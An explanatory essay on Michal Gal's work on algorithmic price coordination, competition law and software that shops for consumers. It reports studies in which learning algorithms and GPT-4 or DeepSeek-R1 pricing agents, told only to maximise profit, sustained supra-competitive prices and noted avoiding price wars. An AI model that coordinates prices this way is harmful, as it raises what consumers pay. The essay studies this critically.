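# Michal Gal on algorithmic collusion, algorithmic consumers and competition law

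## How pricing algorithms can keep prices high without a cartel

Michal Gal is a professor of competition law at the University of Haifa, where she directs the Center for Law and Technology. She is also president of ASCOLA, an international society of about 600 competition researchers. Much of her writing since 2017 is about markets where software sets prices or makes purchases. The main papers are "Algorithmic Consumers" (2017, with Niva Elkin-Koren), "Algorithms as Illegal Agreements" (2019) and "Limiting Algorithmic Coordination" (2023). She has also written on mergers with Daniel Rubinfeld (2023), on AI shopping tools with Amit Zac (2024 and 2025), on the design of competition rules with Jorge Padilla (2024) and on digital platforms with Raz Agranat (2025).

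### Cartels and conscious parallelism

Competitors can keep prices high in two ways, which competition law treats very differently. In a cartel, they agree to fix prices or other terms, which is illegal. Under conscious parallelism, they make no agreement, but each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to any cut by cutting theirs. For example, either of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road could win customers by charging less, but each owner knows that the other would see the new sign and match the price within the hour, so neither cuts its price. Drivers then pay a supra-competitive price, meaning one above the level that competition between the two stations would produce.

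The ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements, so conscious parallelism is generally legal even when it costs buyers as much as a cartel would. Gal gives several reasons for this rule. Firms that take account of their rivals are only responding to market conditions, as firms in competitive markets do, and a remedy that would make them stop is hard to design. Lawyers and economists also believed that the problem was uncommon, because few markets have the right conditions for it. Gal argues that software makes this belief unreliable.

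Economists tend to use the word "collusion" for both kinds of conduct. Gal reserves it for the illegal kind and uses "algorithmic coordination" for conscious parallelism that pricing algorithms reach on their own, without a prior agreement between the firms.

A pricing algorithm is software that takes in market data and sets the price of a product or service. The developer of an expert algorithm fixes all its decision rules in advance. A learning algorithm starts with a goal, such as maximum profit, and derives its own rules from data or by trial and error. Pricing algorithms are common. In a European Commission inquiry that Gal cites, 67% of the firms that tracked competitors' prices daily did so with algorithms, and 35% of those firms also used software to adjust their own prices.

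Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, law professors at Oxford and the University of Tennessee, distinguished four scenarios in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016):

- Firms that have already agreed to fix prices use algorithms to carry out the agreement, as online poster sellers did in the American *Topkins* case.
- Many competitors rely on the same outside pricing service, whose algorithm becomes the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement.
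- A firm uses an expert algorithm that will predictably produce coordination, for example one that follows a market leader's price.
- A learning algorithm, told only to maximise profit, arrives at coordinated pricing by itself.

Gal's 2023 article is about the learning algorithm that needs no human plan, which she considers the most difficult case for the law.

### What coordination requires

Her analysis starts from three conditions that the economist George Stigler said in 1964 sellers must meet to coordinate. They must reach an understanding on terms that suit all of them, be able to detect a seller that departs from those terms, and credibly threaten retaliation so that departing is unprofitable. Later economists added high entry barriers, since otherwise a newcomer can undercut the group and take its customers.

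Human sellers often fail to meet these conditions. When a supplier's orders fall, for example, it cannot easily tell whether the cause is a general slump or a competitor's secret discount. If it cuts its own price to be safe, it may start a price war that nobody intended.

Gal (2017) argued in *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, a note for the OECD, that algorithms make all three of Stigler's conditions easier to meet, and the 2019 article develops the argument in detail. Sellers can reach an understanding more easily because software can use live data on costs, demand and rivals' offers, and can recalculate quickly when any of these change. Any price above the competitive one leaves the sellers better off, so they do not need to find the perfect joint price. Price cuts are easier to detect because many prices are now public online, and a good program may be better than a manager at telling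 a rival's price cut from a change in demand. Rivals can retaliate within seconds. This also reduces the gain from cutting prices, especially where customers make many small purchases, because few of them will notice a lower price before a rival has matched it.

Algorithms do not necessarily raise entry barriers. Gal assumes that these barriers are high, so her argument covers only markets that newcomers cannot readily enter. She also names effects that work against coordination. Personal prices for each customer increase the number of terms sellers would have to converge on, and software can hide a discount in a loyalty scheme. She claims only that, in the same digital market with the same obstacles, sellers with algorithms will find coordination easier than sellers without them.

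### The algorithm as a "recipe for action"

Speed and data only strengthen what human sellers already do. Gal's more original point is that a seller can communicate its future conduct through its algorithm. The mathematician John von Neumann observed in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A pricing algorithm is therefore what Gal calls a "recipe for action", and a competitor who can read it knows how its owner will respond to future price changes, with a certainty that no human seller can offer.

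The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Ordinary game theory predicts that players who face a prisoner's dilemma only once will betray each other. In Tennenholtz's model, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate without needing past dealings or trust.

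Gal illustrates the point with two short programs. Program A calculates the best joint price, assuming B will charge the same, then sets that price, waits ten seconds and looks up B's price. If B's price is equal or higher, A repeats the routine every five seconds. If B's price is lower, A halves its price. Program B looks up A's price, copies it and checks again every five seconds.

An example with invented numbers shows why B's owner would choose to copy. Suppose each unit costs $6, the joint price is $10, and customers buy 100 units a day, split equally between the two sellers. Each earns 50 × $4 = $200 a day. If B instead charged $9 and took every sale, it would earn 100 × $3 = $300, but only if A didn't notice for a whole day. A checks after ten seconds. At an extra $100 a day, B gains about one cent in that time, and then A drops its price to $5. A has no reason to cut either. If it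 cut its price to $9, B would match it within seconds, and each would earn $150 a day instead of $200.

With these numbers, A's retaliation takes its price below cost, so A would lose money on every sale. Rivals might not believe a human seller who threatened this. The threat is more convincing when it is written into code that is already running and that the owner cannot quickly change, which is why Gal treats code that is hard to alter as an aid to coordination. The punishment is crude, though, because program A, as Gal prints it, has no line that raises the price again.

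The example also assumes identical goods, public prices and a seller willing to show its code to a rival. Firms usually guard their code as a trade secret. Gal replies that a firm whose advantage lies in its products has less reason to hide its pricing rules, and that it can reveal only the pricing part of the program, or show it only to chosen readers. A rival does not always need the code, because another algorithm may be able to infer the pricing rule from enough observations of how the seller's prices respond to events. She accepts that this is harder with neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to their developers.

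Programs A and B are expert algorithms, and a person wrote the line of code that halves the price. They show that algorithms can easily coordinate once someone has programmed them to. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning algorithms reach the same result on their own.

### Simulations and petrol stations

In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm was instructed only to maximise its own profit, and they could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. In the basic version there were two sellers, and each unit cost 1. The competitive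 price in that market is about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would charge about 1.92.

The algorithms almost always settled on prices well above the competitive level but below the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high level. The algorithms had learned the retaliation Stigler described without being programmed to do it. The result held when costs and demand changed. Its main weakness, which Gal acknowledges, is that the algorithms needed a very long time to learn.

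Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used price records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. No list of adopters existed, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used a proxy for the brand's decision to adopt, which should not depend on the circumstances of any one station.

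Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant increase in margins after adopting pricing algorithms. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by about 38% if both did. The rise began roughly a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with slow learning. The stations also became quicker to match each other's price cuts.

Gal reports that this research found a 9–28% increase in prices, but the study's percentages are for margins, the gap between the retail and the wholesale price. Assad and colleagues gave the 28% figure in their 2020 version, for margins where two stations both adopted pricing algorithms. The 9% matches the average increase in margins across all adopting stations in the 2021 version. Pump prices rose much less in percentage terms. In the 2021 version, they rose by 0.6 cents a litre on average and by 4 cents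 where both stations adopted, or about 3% if a litre costs €1.35.

The estimates changed as the research progressed. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase in margins at about 15%, rising to almost 40% where every station in a small market adopted the software. In the final article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) likewise found higher margins in markets of two or three stations only when all of them adopted it. This is strong evidence that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only forecast demand better should have helped isolated stations too. It is weaker evidence of independent learning, because the researchers could not see which software each station used, and two neighbours with the same supplier would fit the hub-and-spoke scenario better. Clark and Ershov also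 say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

### The sceptics

Several scholars doubted that this would matter much outside the laboratory. Ashwin Ittoo and Nicolas Petit, professors of information systems and of law at Liège, argued in 2017 that learning algorithms would struggle in real markets, which have many variables, because training takes time and firms do not know their rivals' strategies or input costs. They thought algorithms help only where one last obstacle to coordination remains. The economist Ulrich Schwalbe thought algorithms could coordinate, but less quickly and easily than lawyers tended to assume. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel went further in 2020, calling the subject fundamentally unimportant for antitrust because there were no conclusive empirical studies and hardly any cases.

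Gal has a good explanation for the lack of cases, which is that nobody has grounds to sue over algorithmic coordination if it is legal. She replies to Ittoo and Petit that nobody knows how many markets are one obstacle away from coordination, and that some obstacles, such as limited computing power and opaque prices, are shrinking. She is less persuasive when she points to programs that taught themselves chess well enough to beat the world champion and asks whether coordinating prices is much harder. A chess program can improve simply by getting better at winning, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Skill at beating an opponent does not obviously help sellers coordinate, since they have to settle on one of many possible prices and then resist the temptation to undercut it.

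Gal concedes that every study up to 2023 offered only proof of concept "in simple market settings with commoditized goods". She expects coordination to be especially difficult when sales are large and infrequent, prices are hidden, or each customer sees a different price.

### Experiments since 2024

Later work has partly supported the sceptics. Most of the early simulations used Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in every possible pairing. The goods were identical and the cheaper seller took every sale. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at or near the competitive price. Gal had suggested that algorithms might have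 their greatest impact in markets for interchangeable goods, but this was wrong for most of the algorithms tested. Among the exceptions, two copies of a common method called UCB kept prices close to the ceiling.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, arrive already trained and so avoid the long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. In each of 300 rounds, it received the recent prices and its own earlier notes, then set a price. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions.

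Both sets of instructions led to prices above the competitive level. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to profits close to a monopolist's, while instructions that mentioned that a lower price sells more units led to lower prices. The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war, and when the researchers inserted such a sentence into an agent's notes, its next price went up. The main finding held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

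How well this carries over to real markets depends on how much the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with the open model DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The table shows the percentage by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
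| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The last rows bear on a suggestion in Gal's 2017 note that algorithms might make coordination possible among many competitors, not only in markets with a few. In this experiment, coordination had almost disappeared with five competitors. Fish and colleagues, however, found that high prices survived when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so the two studies differ on how much variety it takes to restore competition.

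Small choices by the user can also determine whether prices stay high. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language models that were given the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high, even when the goods were identical. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models instead received a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds. All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such uses are too recent to have produced public data on any significant scale.

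Other research questions whether coordination needs retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a market in which one seller adopts a learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses its own method. The first seller's algorithm only needs to be "no-regret", meaning that in the long run it earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have. The second seller can draw its prices at random from a fixed range and ignore what its rival does.

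They proved that each seller can then earn at least a fixed fraction of what a monopolist would. The proof guarantees only a small fraction, but their numerical calculations suggest that prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly price. Because the second seller's prices are sometimes high, the learning algorithm learns that it earns no more by charging low prices than by charging a high price and selling only when its rival's price is even higher. The second seller can then also sell at good prices, without ever reacting to anything, because its rival charges so much.

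Many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, define collusion by a scheme of rewards and punishments, and some have proposed that regulators look for such schemes in the code. Regulators would find none in this market, because neither program contains a threat. For some no-regret algorithms, there is also a matching price range from which neither seller would gain by switching to another method.

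## When Gal would treat a pricing algorithm as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American ban on restraints of trade, requires an agreement, which courts have struggled to define. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court accepted that an agreement may be tacit, or not openly stated, but held that conscious parallelism is not an agreement. Gal points out that the Court has never explained how to distinguish tacit agreement from conscious parallelism. In both, sellers consider how their rivals will react, some information passes between them, and they intend to coordinate.

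In her 2019 article, Gal examines how far the loosely defined term "agreement" can cover software. She considers only whether an agreement exists, not who would be liable for it.

### Algorithms that carry out a cartel

In 2015 the US Department of Justice brought a case against David Topkins, who sold posters online. He and other sellers had agreed on prices, then designed and shared pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement. The algorithms were secondary, because the agreement would have been just as illegal if the sellers had changed every price by hand.

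Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested a test for such cases in 2017: replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If competitors may not let Bob fix their prices, they may not let software do it either. Gal agrees that this test settles many easy cases, but rejects Ohlhausen's broader view that existing law can deal with pricing algorithms. An algorithm can do things Bob cannot, such as check every rival's price each second and let rivals read exactly how it will respond to their next move.

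### Expected and learned coordination

The cases are harder when competitors have never discussed prices. In what Gal calls expected coordination, a programmer predicts how rivals will respond and writes the pricing rules accordingly. In her example, program A leads and halves its price when undercut, while program B follows by copying A's price. In learned coordination, an algorithm learns by itself that coordinating is profitable.

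Gal starts from the principle that the law should not treat software more harshly than people. Suppose the firms in a market have practised conscious parallelism for years, and each then automates the pricing benchmark it has always used. If the software makes coordination no easier, automating the benchmark does not create an agreement. She finds it harder to judge software that does what human sellers may lawfully do, such as watching for price cuts and matching them, but does it so much better that coordination becomes easier.

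She then looks for the usual elements of an agreement. Software has no intent of its own, so she looks to the intent of the people who write it or use it as their tool. This works well for expected coordination, where somebody chose to write the line of code that punishes a rival. Communication is not a serious obstacle either, because lawyers generally accept that a well-understood signal can express assent without words, and program A is such a signal to any rival who reads it.

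An agreement also requires a "meeting of minds", which is harder to apply to algorithms. Gal cites Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, who thinks the phrase covers firms that coordinate by understanding each other's reasoning well enough to predict each other's prices. Algorithms can do this, but so can two petrol station owners who watch each other's price signs. Gal assumes that the owners' conduct is legal, so Kaplow's definition cannot be used to tell which algorithms are illegal.

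Gal argues that even when an algorithm learns to coordinate, using it is still a conscious, avoidable act. People set its goal and supply the cases from which it learns. They can also rule out certain strategies, just as the makers of a self-driving car must limit what it may do. She thinks that failing to build in such a limit, when they could have, should count against them. She also rejects the excuse that a learning algorithm is a black box, relying on the data scientist Avigdor Gal's argument that programmers can find out fairly easily how the data led to a decision.

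This argument shows that people are responsible for the software, but not that they agreed to anything. The maker of a self-driving car can be liable for a crash because carelessness may be enough in accident law. An agreement requires an understanding with someone else, and a firm that merely fails to stop its algorithm from coordinating has not reached one, even if it knows about the coordination. A retailer that notices its algorithm and a rival's no longer undercut each other, and leaves its own running, is in the same position as the two petrol station owners.

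It is also unclear what the programmer should have ruled out. An algorithm barred from using rivals' prices could not respond to a competitor's discount, and barring threats might not be enough, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high without any threat in the code. Gal says that treating a learning algorithm as an avoidable act does not necessarily make anyone liable. In her 2023 article, she describes such algorithms as typically complex and opaque, which is in tension with her earlier dismissal of the black-box excuse. She also acknowledges that intent is a problem if neither the developer nor the user foresaw the coordination.

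### Plus factors and facilitating practices

Courts therefore look for evidence beyond parallel prices, called plus factors, from which they can infer an agreement. Some plus factors rule out other explanations. For example, several firms that submit similar bids for a made-to-order product are unlikely to have arrived at those prices independently. Gal notes that algorithms weaken this kind of evidence because they make it more plausible that sellers reached the same price without an agreement.

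Other plus factors are acts that the firms could have avoided, such as meeting without a legitimate reason or telling each other privately about future price changes. Courts are more reluctant to infer an agreement from public announcements, which also inform customers and shareholders. William Page, a law professor at the University of Florida, has proposed a similar definition of tacit agreement. Competitors make one, even without exchanging promises, if they clarify their intentions through communication that has no efficiency justification and then act accordingly.

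A facilitating practice is an avoidable act that makes it easier for competitors to coordinate. One example is a shop's promise to match any lower price. The promise appeals to customers, but it also lets rivals know that a discount will win them little business. Customers also help the shop monitor its rivals by reporting lower prices elsewhere.

Donald Turner, another Harvard professor, suggested in 1962 that adopting a facilitating practice could be illegal in itself, but the law never adopted this view. Courts treat such practices as a kind of plus factor. If firms have no good reason for a practice except that it helps them coordinate, a court may infer that they have agreed to do so.

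### Gal's three questions and five red flags

Gal proposes three questions for deciding whether an algorithm is an illegal facilitating practice:

1. Does it make it significantly easier for sellers to reach or maintain a jointly profitable price? If not, it is legal.
2. Is there a neutral or procompetitive justification for using it? If not, it is illegal.
3. Do these benefits outweigh the help it gives to coordination, and is that help needed to obtain them? It is legal only if the answer to both is yes.

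Because almost every pricing algorithm has some benefit, most disputes would depend on the third question. Gal would examine each function of a program separately, so that a firm could not use the savings from the rest of the code to justify a line that punishes rivals.

She also wants firms to know in advance what they may not do. She cites a rule of thumb from the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, that a ban should take fewer than twenty words to explain. Her three questions are much longer than that, but she also gives five more concrete "red flags". Where competitors charge similar, supra-competitive prices, the authorities should investigate if:

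- the competitors knowingly use similar algorithms although better ones are available;
- they knowingly use similar market data although better sources exist;
- they train learning algorithms on similar cases although better ones are readily available;
- a firm makes its algorithm or data easier for competitors to see, and they take steps to look;
- a firm locks its algorithm so that it is difficult to change.

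The first three protect firms that all buy the same product because it is the best available. They also leave some coordination uncovered, since firms may coordinate just as easily through the best product as through a poor one.

The last red flag shows how the test works. Suppose an online shop locks its pricing rule for six months, and the rule matches any price cut within seconds. The lock helps coordination because rivals know that the shop cannot change its response. The shop might offer a neutral justification, such as preventing staff mistakes, but it could prevent the same mistakes by requiring two managers to approve each change. The lock is therefore unnecessary, and the shop fails the third question. The remedy is to forbid the lock. Gal adds that if only one firm has acted, this may be an attempt to reach an agreement rather than an agreement.

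The result for programs A and B is less clear. Both make coordination easier, but they also have a legitimate use because automatic pricing saves labour. Program A fails the third question, since its owner could save the same labour without calculating a joint price or halving the price as punishment. Program B only copies A's price. Gal thinks a leader and a follower can form an agreement even if their programs differ, but shops also match rivals' prices when they are competing. The best evidence against B's owner would be the fourth red flag, that A's owner revealed the code and B's owner read it. That evidence would be missing if B's owner inferred the rule from A's prices.

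The test also lacks a separate step for deciding whether the firms agreed. Plus factors are evidence of an agreement, but the three questions lead directly to "legal" or "illegal". A judge who applied the questions literally would come close to following Turner's proposal, which the courts have not adopted.

### Cases the test does not reach

Gal concedes that the five red flags would miss many harmful cases. If firms independently adopt algorithms that only react to the market, they may keep prices high without raising any of the flags. Courts could cover these cases by treating every algorithm that helps coordination as a plus factor, but she considers this highly problematic because it would discourage useful software.

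An agreement is hardest to prove in the markets where high prices are most likely, a problem Kaplow calls the "paradox of proof". Eight sellers who offer secret discounts would probably have to talk to each other to keep prices high, which could leave evidence of an agreement. Two sellers with public prices may not need any contact. Gal argues that algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the need for contact.

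Kaplow proposes interpreting "agreement" broadly enough to include conscious parallelism. He argues that the distinction between the two is blurry and does not serve social welfare, and that some Supreme Court precedents are broad enough to support his reading. Firms would have to set prices as if they faced each other only once, with no later opportunity to retaliate, and penalties would have to be high enough to make them do so. Gal finds his case on the meaning of the word convincing but has practical doubts, because firms need to know what the law forbids and courts need to be able to apply it.

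Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, once held a similar view. He argued that a seller can make an offer by raising its price and that a rival can accept by following. He abandoned this position in a 2014 review of Kaplow's book. Gal reports that he had come to doubt that punishing tacit coordination would do more good than harm.

The economist Joseph Harrington would instead ban certain pricing algorithms, using the FTC's separate powers over unfair competition. His ban would cover some algorithms that base their prices on a competitor's past prices, and Gal thinks it would probably include those that match prices. Program B would then be illegal even if its owner had never heard of program A's code. The ban is clearer than Gal's test, but it could also stop a shop from matching a discount to keep its customers. It would also miss an algorithm Gal describes in 2023 that never looks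 at rivals' prices and learns only from how its own sales respond.

In the 2023 article, Gal treats fully autonomous coordination as legal. Even an algorithm instructed to "Never breach antitrust law" could therefore coordinate. Her red flags cover avoidable acts that help algorithms coordinate, such as locking or revealing the code. They do not cover what she calls the "hardcore case", where algorithms coordinate without any such acts.

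She also considers treating the firms as a joint monopoly, but doubts this would help. Joint monopolies are rarely proved, and American law does not ban high prices as such. A court would have to find that the firms had monopolized the market, usually by excluding competitors, but algorithms can keep prices high without excluding anyone.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

Recent American cases and statutes mainly concern software that competitors share. In the largest dispute, over RealPage programs that recommend rents to landlords, renters sued, alleging a conspiracy to inflate rents across the United States. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to create a $359,925,000 fund and change their practices, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A federal court has approved the settlement,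 as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (November 2026).

Public authorities brought a separate case in North Carolina. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The property manager Willow Bridge has also settled. The allegations fit the hub-and-spoke scenario and resemble Gal's first two red flags, similar algorithms and similar data. The settlements do not establish whether she is right that such conduct can amount to an agreement.

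The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that this data can be publicly available. However, using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or where someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price or terms.

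The conspiracy rule changes little. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 325* (2025), described an earlier version of the bill as a clarification of existing law. The coercion rule goes beyond Gal's analysis because it does not require an agreement between competitors. According to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025), legislators first planned to ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data but dropped the idea.

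The same statute makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but those facts no longer have to tend to exclude independent action. This reduces the paradox of proof at this stage, though plaintiffs must still prove the conspiracy later. The statute does not cover firms that independently use their own algorithms, so it leaves out most learned coordination.

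New York has gone further, but only for housing. Its law, in effect since 15 December 2025, treats a landlord's use of certain software as an unlawful agreement in itself. The main provision covers landlords who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" (quoted in Rosen, *Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). Software suppliers can also be liable, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's prohibition on algorithmic rental pricing programs goes into effect* (2025).

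For this one market, New York has adopted something close to Turner's approach, since a court does not have to infer an agreement from the use of the software. The statute also partly settles whether landlords are liable for failing to prevent coordination. A landlord who recklessly ignores what the software does can be liable, but carelessness is not enough.

European law comes closer to covering the autonomous case. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*, adopted in September 2026, several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination, without an agreement. The Commission considers whether the firms can reach common terms, monitor each other, deter price cuts and withstand pressure from competitors and customers. These factors closely match Stigler's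 conditions and the later one about entry barriers.

The Commission expects algorithms to help even dissimilar firms coordinate and to make rivals' conduct easier to observe. It says their growing use may lead to more findings of collective dominance. It does not require proof of a threat or actual retaliation, but it does require a credible deterrent. That requirement could exclude markets like the one Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, where one seller never reacts to the other.

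Holding a dominant position is legal, so the authorities must also prove an abuse. The guidelines cover only conduct that excludes competitors. For example, they could apply if three retailers with coordinating algorithms cut prices below cost to drive out a newcomer, but not if the retailers only charged high prices. Gal's objection to joint-monopoly rules is weaker in Europe, because a dominant firm can also break Article 102 by charging excessive prices. The Commission says its principles for assessing dominance are relevant to excessive-pricing cases too, but acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

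## Algorithms that buy for consumers, and who controls them

Sellers find it easiest to keep prices high when many customers buy small quantities at posted prices, because no single order is worth a discount. Gal therefore also considers whether software that shops for consumers might make it harder for sellers to coordinate, even if sellers' own software helps them do so.

### From comparing offers to buying

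In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) use the title term for software that identifies a consumer's need, chooses a product and completes the purchase on the consumer's behalf. Comparison sites such as Kayak and Expedia, which collect flight prices, and TripAdvisor and Yelp, which provide ratings, still leave the consumer to read the results and decide. An algorithmic consumer may buy a product without involving the person at all.

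Their main example is a program that buys pet food. It works in four stages:

1. It collects data. Sensors on the pet and in the food bag show how the animal is doing and how much food is left. Other sources supply sellers' offers and news of seasonal illnesses.
2. It analyses the data to work out what the household needs. If the owner has just adopted a second pet, for example, it may predict that the household will need twice as much food.
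3. It chooses a product by weighing those needs and the owner's preferences, whether stated or inferred from past behaviour, against the offers.
4. It negotiates, orders, pays and arranges delivery.

In 2017, a Samsung washing machine that used IBM technology could already order its own detergent and tell the owner afterwards.

### Benefits and harms

The most obvious benefit is lower search costs, since software can compare far more offers than a pet owner could check in an evening. It can also predict price changes and read contract terms that people skip. That would give sellers a reason to offer fairer terms, which would also help people who do their own shopping. Attractive packaging has no effect on software, and software need not keep buying the same brand out of habit.

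Gal and Elkin-Koren also describe several harms:

- Consumers lose some autonomy, because they choose the algorithm and the algorithm chooses the product.
- The software may misjudge what they want, and they may never learn what they missed.
- It gathers large amounts of personal data, which hackers could steal.
- Its designer may steer purchases for the designer's own benefit.
- People may miss the social side of shopping, or dislike choices they do not understand.
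- The owners of successful programs may gain power over both consumers and sellers, which would increase inequality.

Software could benefit its owner by breaking a habit of always buying the same food, but software that learns from past orders could instead reinforce the habit. The result depends on whether the designer programs it to find the most suitable food or to predict what the owner would have bought.

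Even a good program may not save its user much money, because its provider can keep part of the savings, especially if users would find it hard to leave. A pet owner who cannot transfer years of her pet's records to a competing program may stay with a provider that charges too much.

### How pooled buying could undercut coordination

In her 2023 article, Gal points out that models of algorithmic coordination assume public prices and small, frequent purchases. Algorithmic consumers could change both by pooling many people's purchases into larger, less frequent orders.

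Suppose two pet-food sellers each pay $6 a bag, charge $10 and sell 50 bags a day. As with programs A and B, a seller would gain almost nothing from a public price cut. Now suppose half the customers use the same buying program, which combines a month of their orders into one order for 1,500 bags. It offers the whole order to the first seller that accepts $9 a bag. That seller earns 1,500 × $3 = $4,500. If both sellers refused and the group bought equally from each at $10, each would earn 750 × $4 = $3,000. A seller therefore earns $1,500 more by accepting, and its rival cannot respond until the order has gone.

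The other seller's software could still retaliate afterwards. Each seller also earns $100 a day from customers outside the group (25 bags × $4), so a price war that brought the public price down to $6 would wipe out the extra $1,500 in 15 days. Gal therefore suggests that a large group could negotiate offline, although a person might have to do it. The public price would then stay at $10, and the other seller's software would detect no price cut to punish.

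The losing seller would notice the missing orders, but Gal argues that it would have more trouble telling whether a competitor had offered a discount or demand had fallen. This is less convincing given her earlier argument that good software may distinguish the two better than a manager can. In the example, the losing seller's sales fall by half overnight, which would be hard to mistake for a slump. A smaller group would be harder to detect, but its order would also give sellers less reason to offer a discount.

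The program could also refuse to pay more than a certain price, or delay its orders until prices fall. One pet owner who refuses to pay $10 has little effect, but a large group could cost a seller a month of sales. Gal acknowledges that this works only if the buyers can wait. Delay also makes demand harder for sellers to estimate, which may not help buyers, because two economic studies she cites found that more precise estimates of demand generally make it harder for sellers to keep prices high together.

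Gal and Elkin-Koren had already suggested that a program could detect coordinating sellers and buy nothing from them until they lowered their prices. It could also reserve part of its purchases for a new supplier, such as by buying a tenth of its pet food from a new brand. This would help newcomers enter the market, and coordination depends on keeping them out.

Both strategies have a free-rider problem. A consumer whose program rejects the cheapest bag pays more today, while every buyer benefits if competition improves later. Pet owners would therefore have a reason to choose a program that buys the cheapest suitable food. The program would also have to work out whether high prices result from coordination or from ordinary high costs. Gal and Elkin-Koren accept that this requires sophisticated modelling, but think advances in economics and data science are making it easier.

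Pooling also hides individual demand. A seller that sees only one large buyer cannot charge a wealthy pet owner more than a student. The student may pay more, though, if the seller would otherwise have offered her a lower personal price. Pooling could also help sellers coordinate, because it removes personal pricing, which Gal considers an obstacle to coordination.

### The limits of buyer power

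Buyer groups can themselves break competition law, and Gal and Elkin-Koren see no reason to exempt groups formed by software. They cite American guidance that assumed joint purchasing was good for competition if the group bought less than 35% of the product sold in the market. The group in the example, with half the market, would be well over that threshold. A very powerful buyer may get lower prices at first, but it can discourage suppliers from investing or entering the market.

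Pet owners who independently choose the same program have not made an agreement with each other. Gal and Elkin-Koren would not presume that the owners know of any harm to competition, at least in the absence of gross negligence. The program's designer is more exposed to liability, because the designer may know or be able to predict that the program will exclude a supplier. Gal and Elkin-Koren would allow a program to refuse to buy from a powerful seller if the refusal is proportionate and very likely to improve competition in the long run. Buying programs might also coordinate with each other, using the same methods as sellers' programs.

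Another problem is that the program may serve someone other than the consumer. A platform that supplies both the buying program and the pet food could steer customers to its own brand. Ezrachi and Stucke, who set out the four scenarios for pricing algorithms, expected existing platforms to end up controlling these buying programs. Gal and Elkin-Koren were less pessimistic about the long run because they thought sensors in homes, cars and appliances would spread useful data among more firms, making it harder for any one firm to control it all.

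### Three problems for regulators

Gal and Elkin-Koren say that new algorithmic consumers need access to consumers, access to data and protection from exclusionary conduct by competitors.

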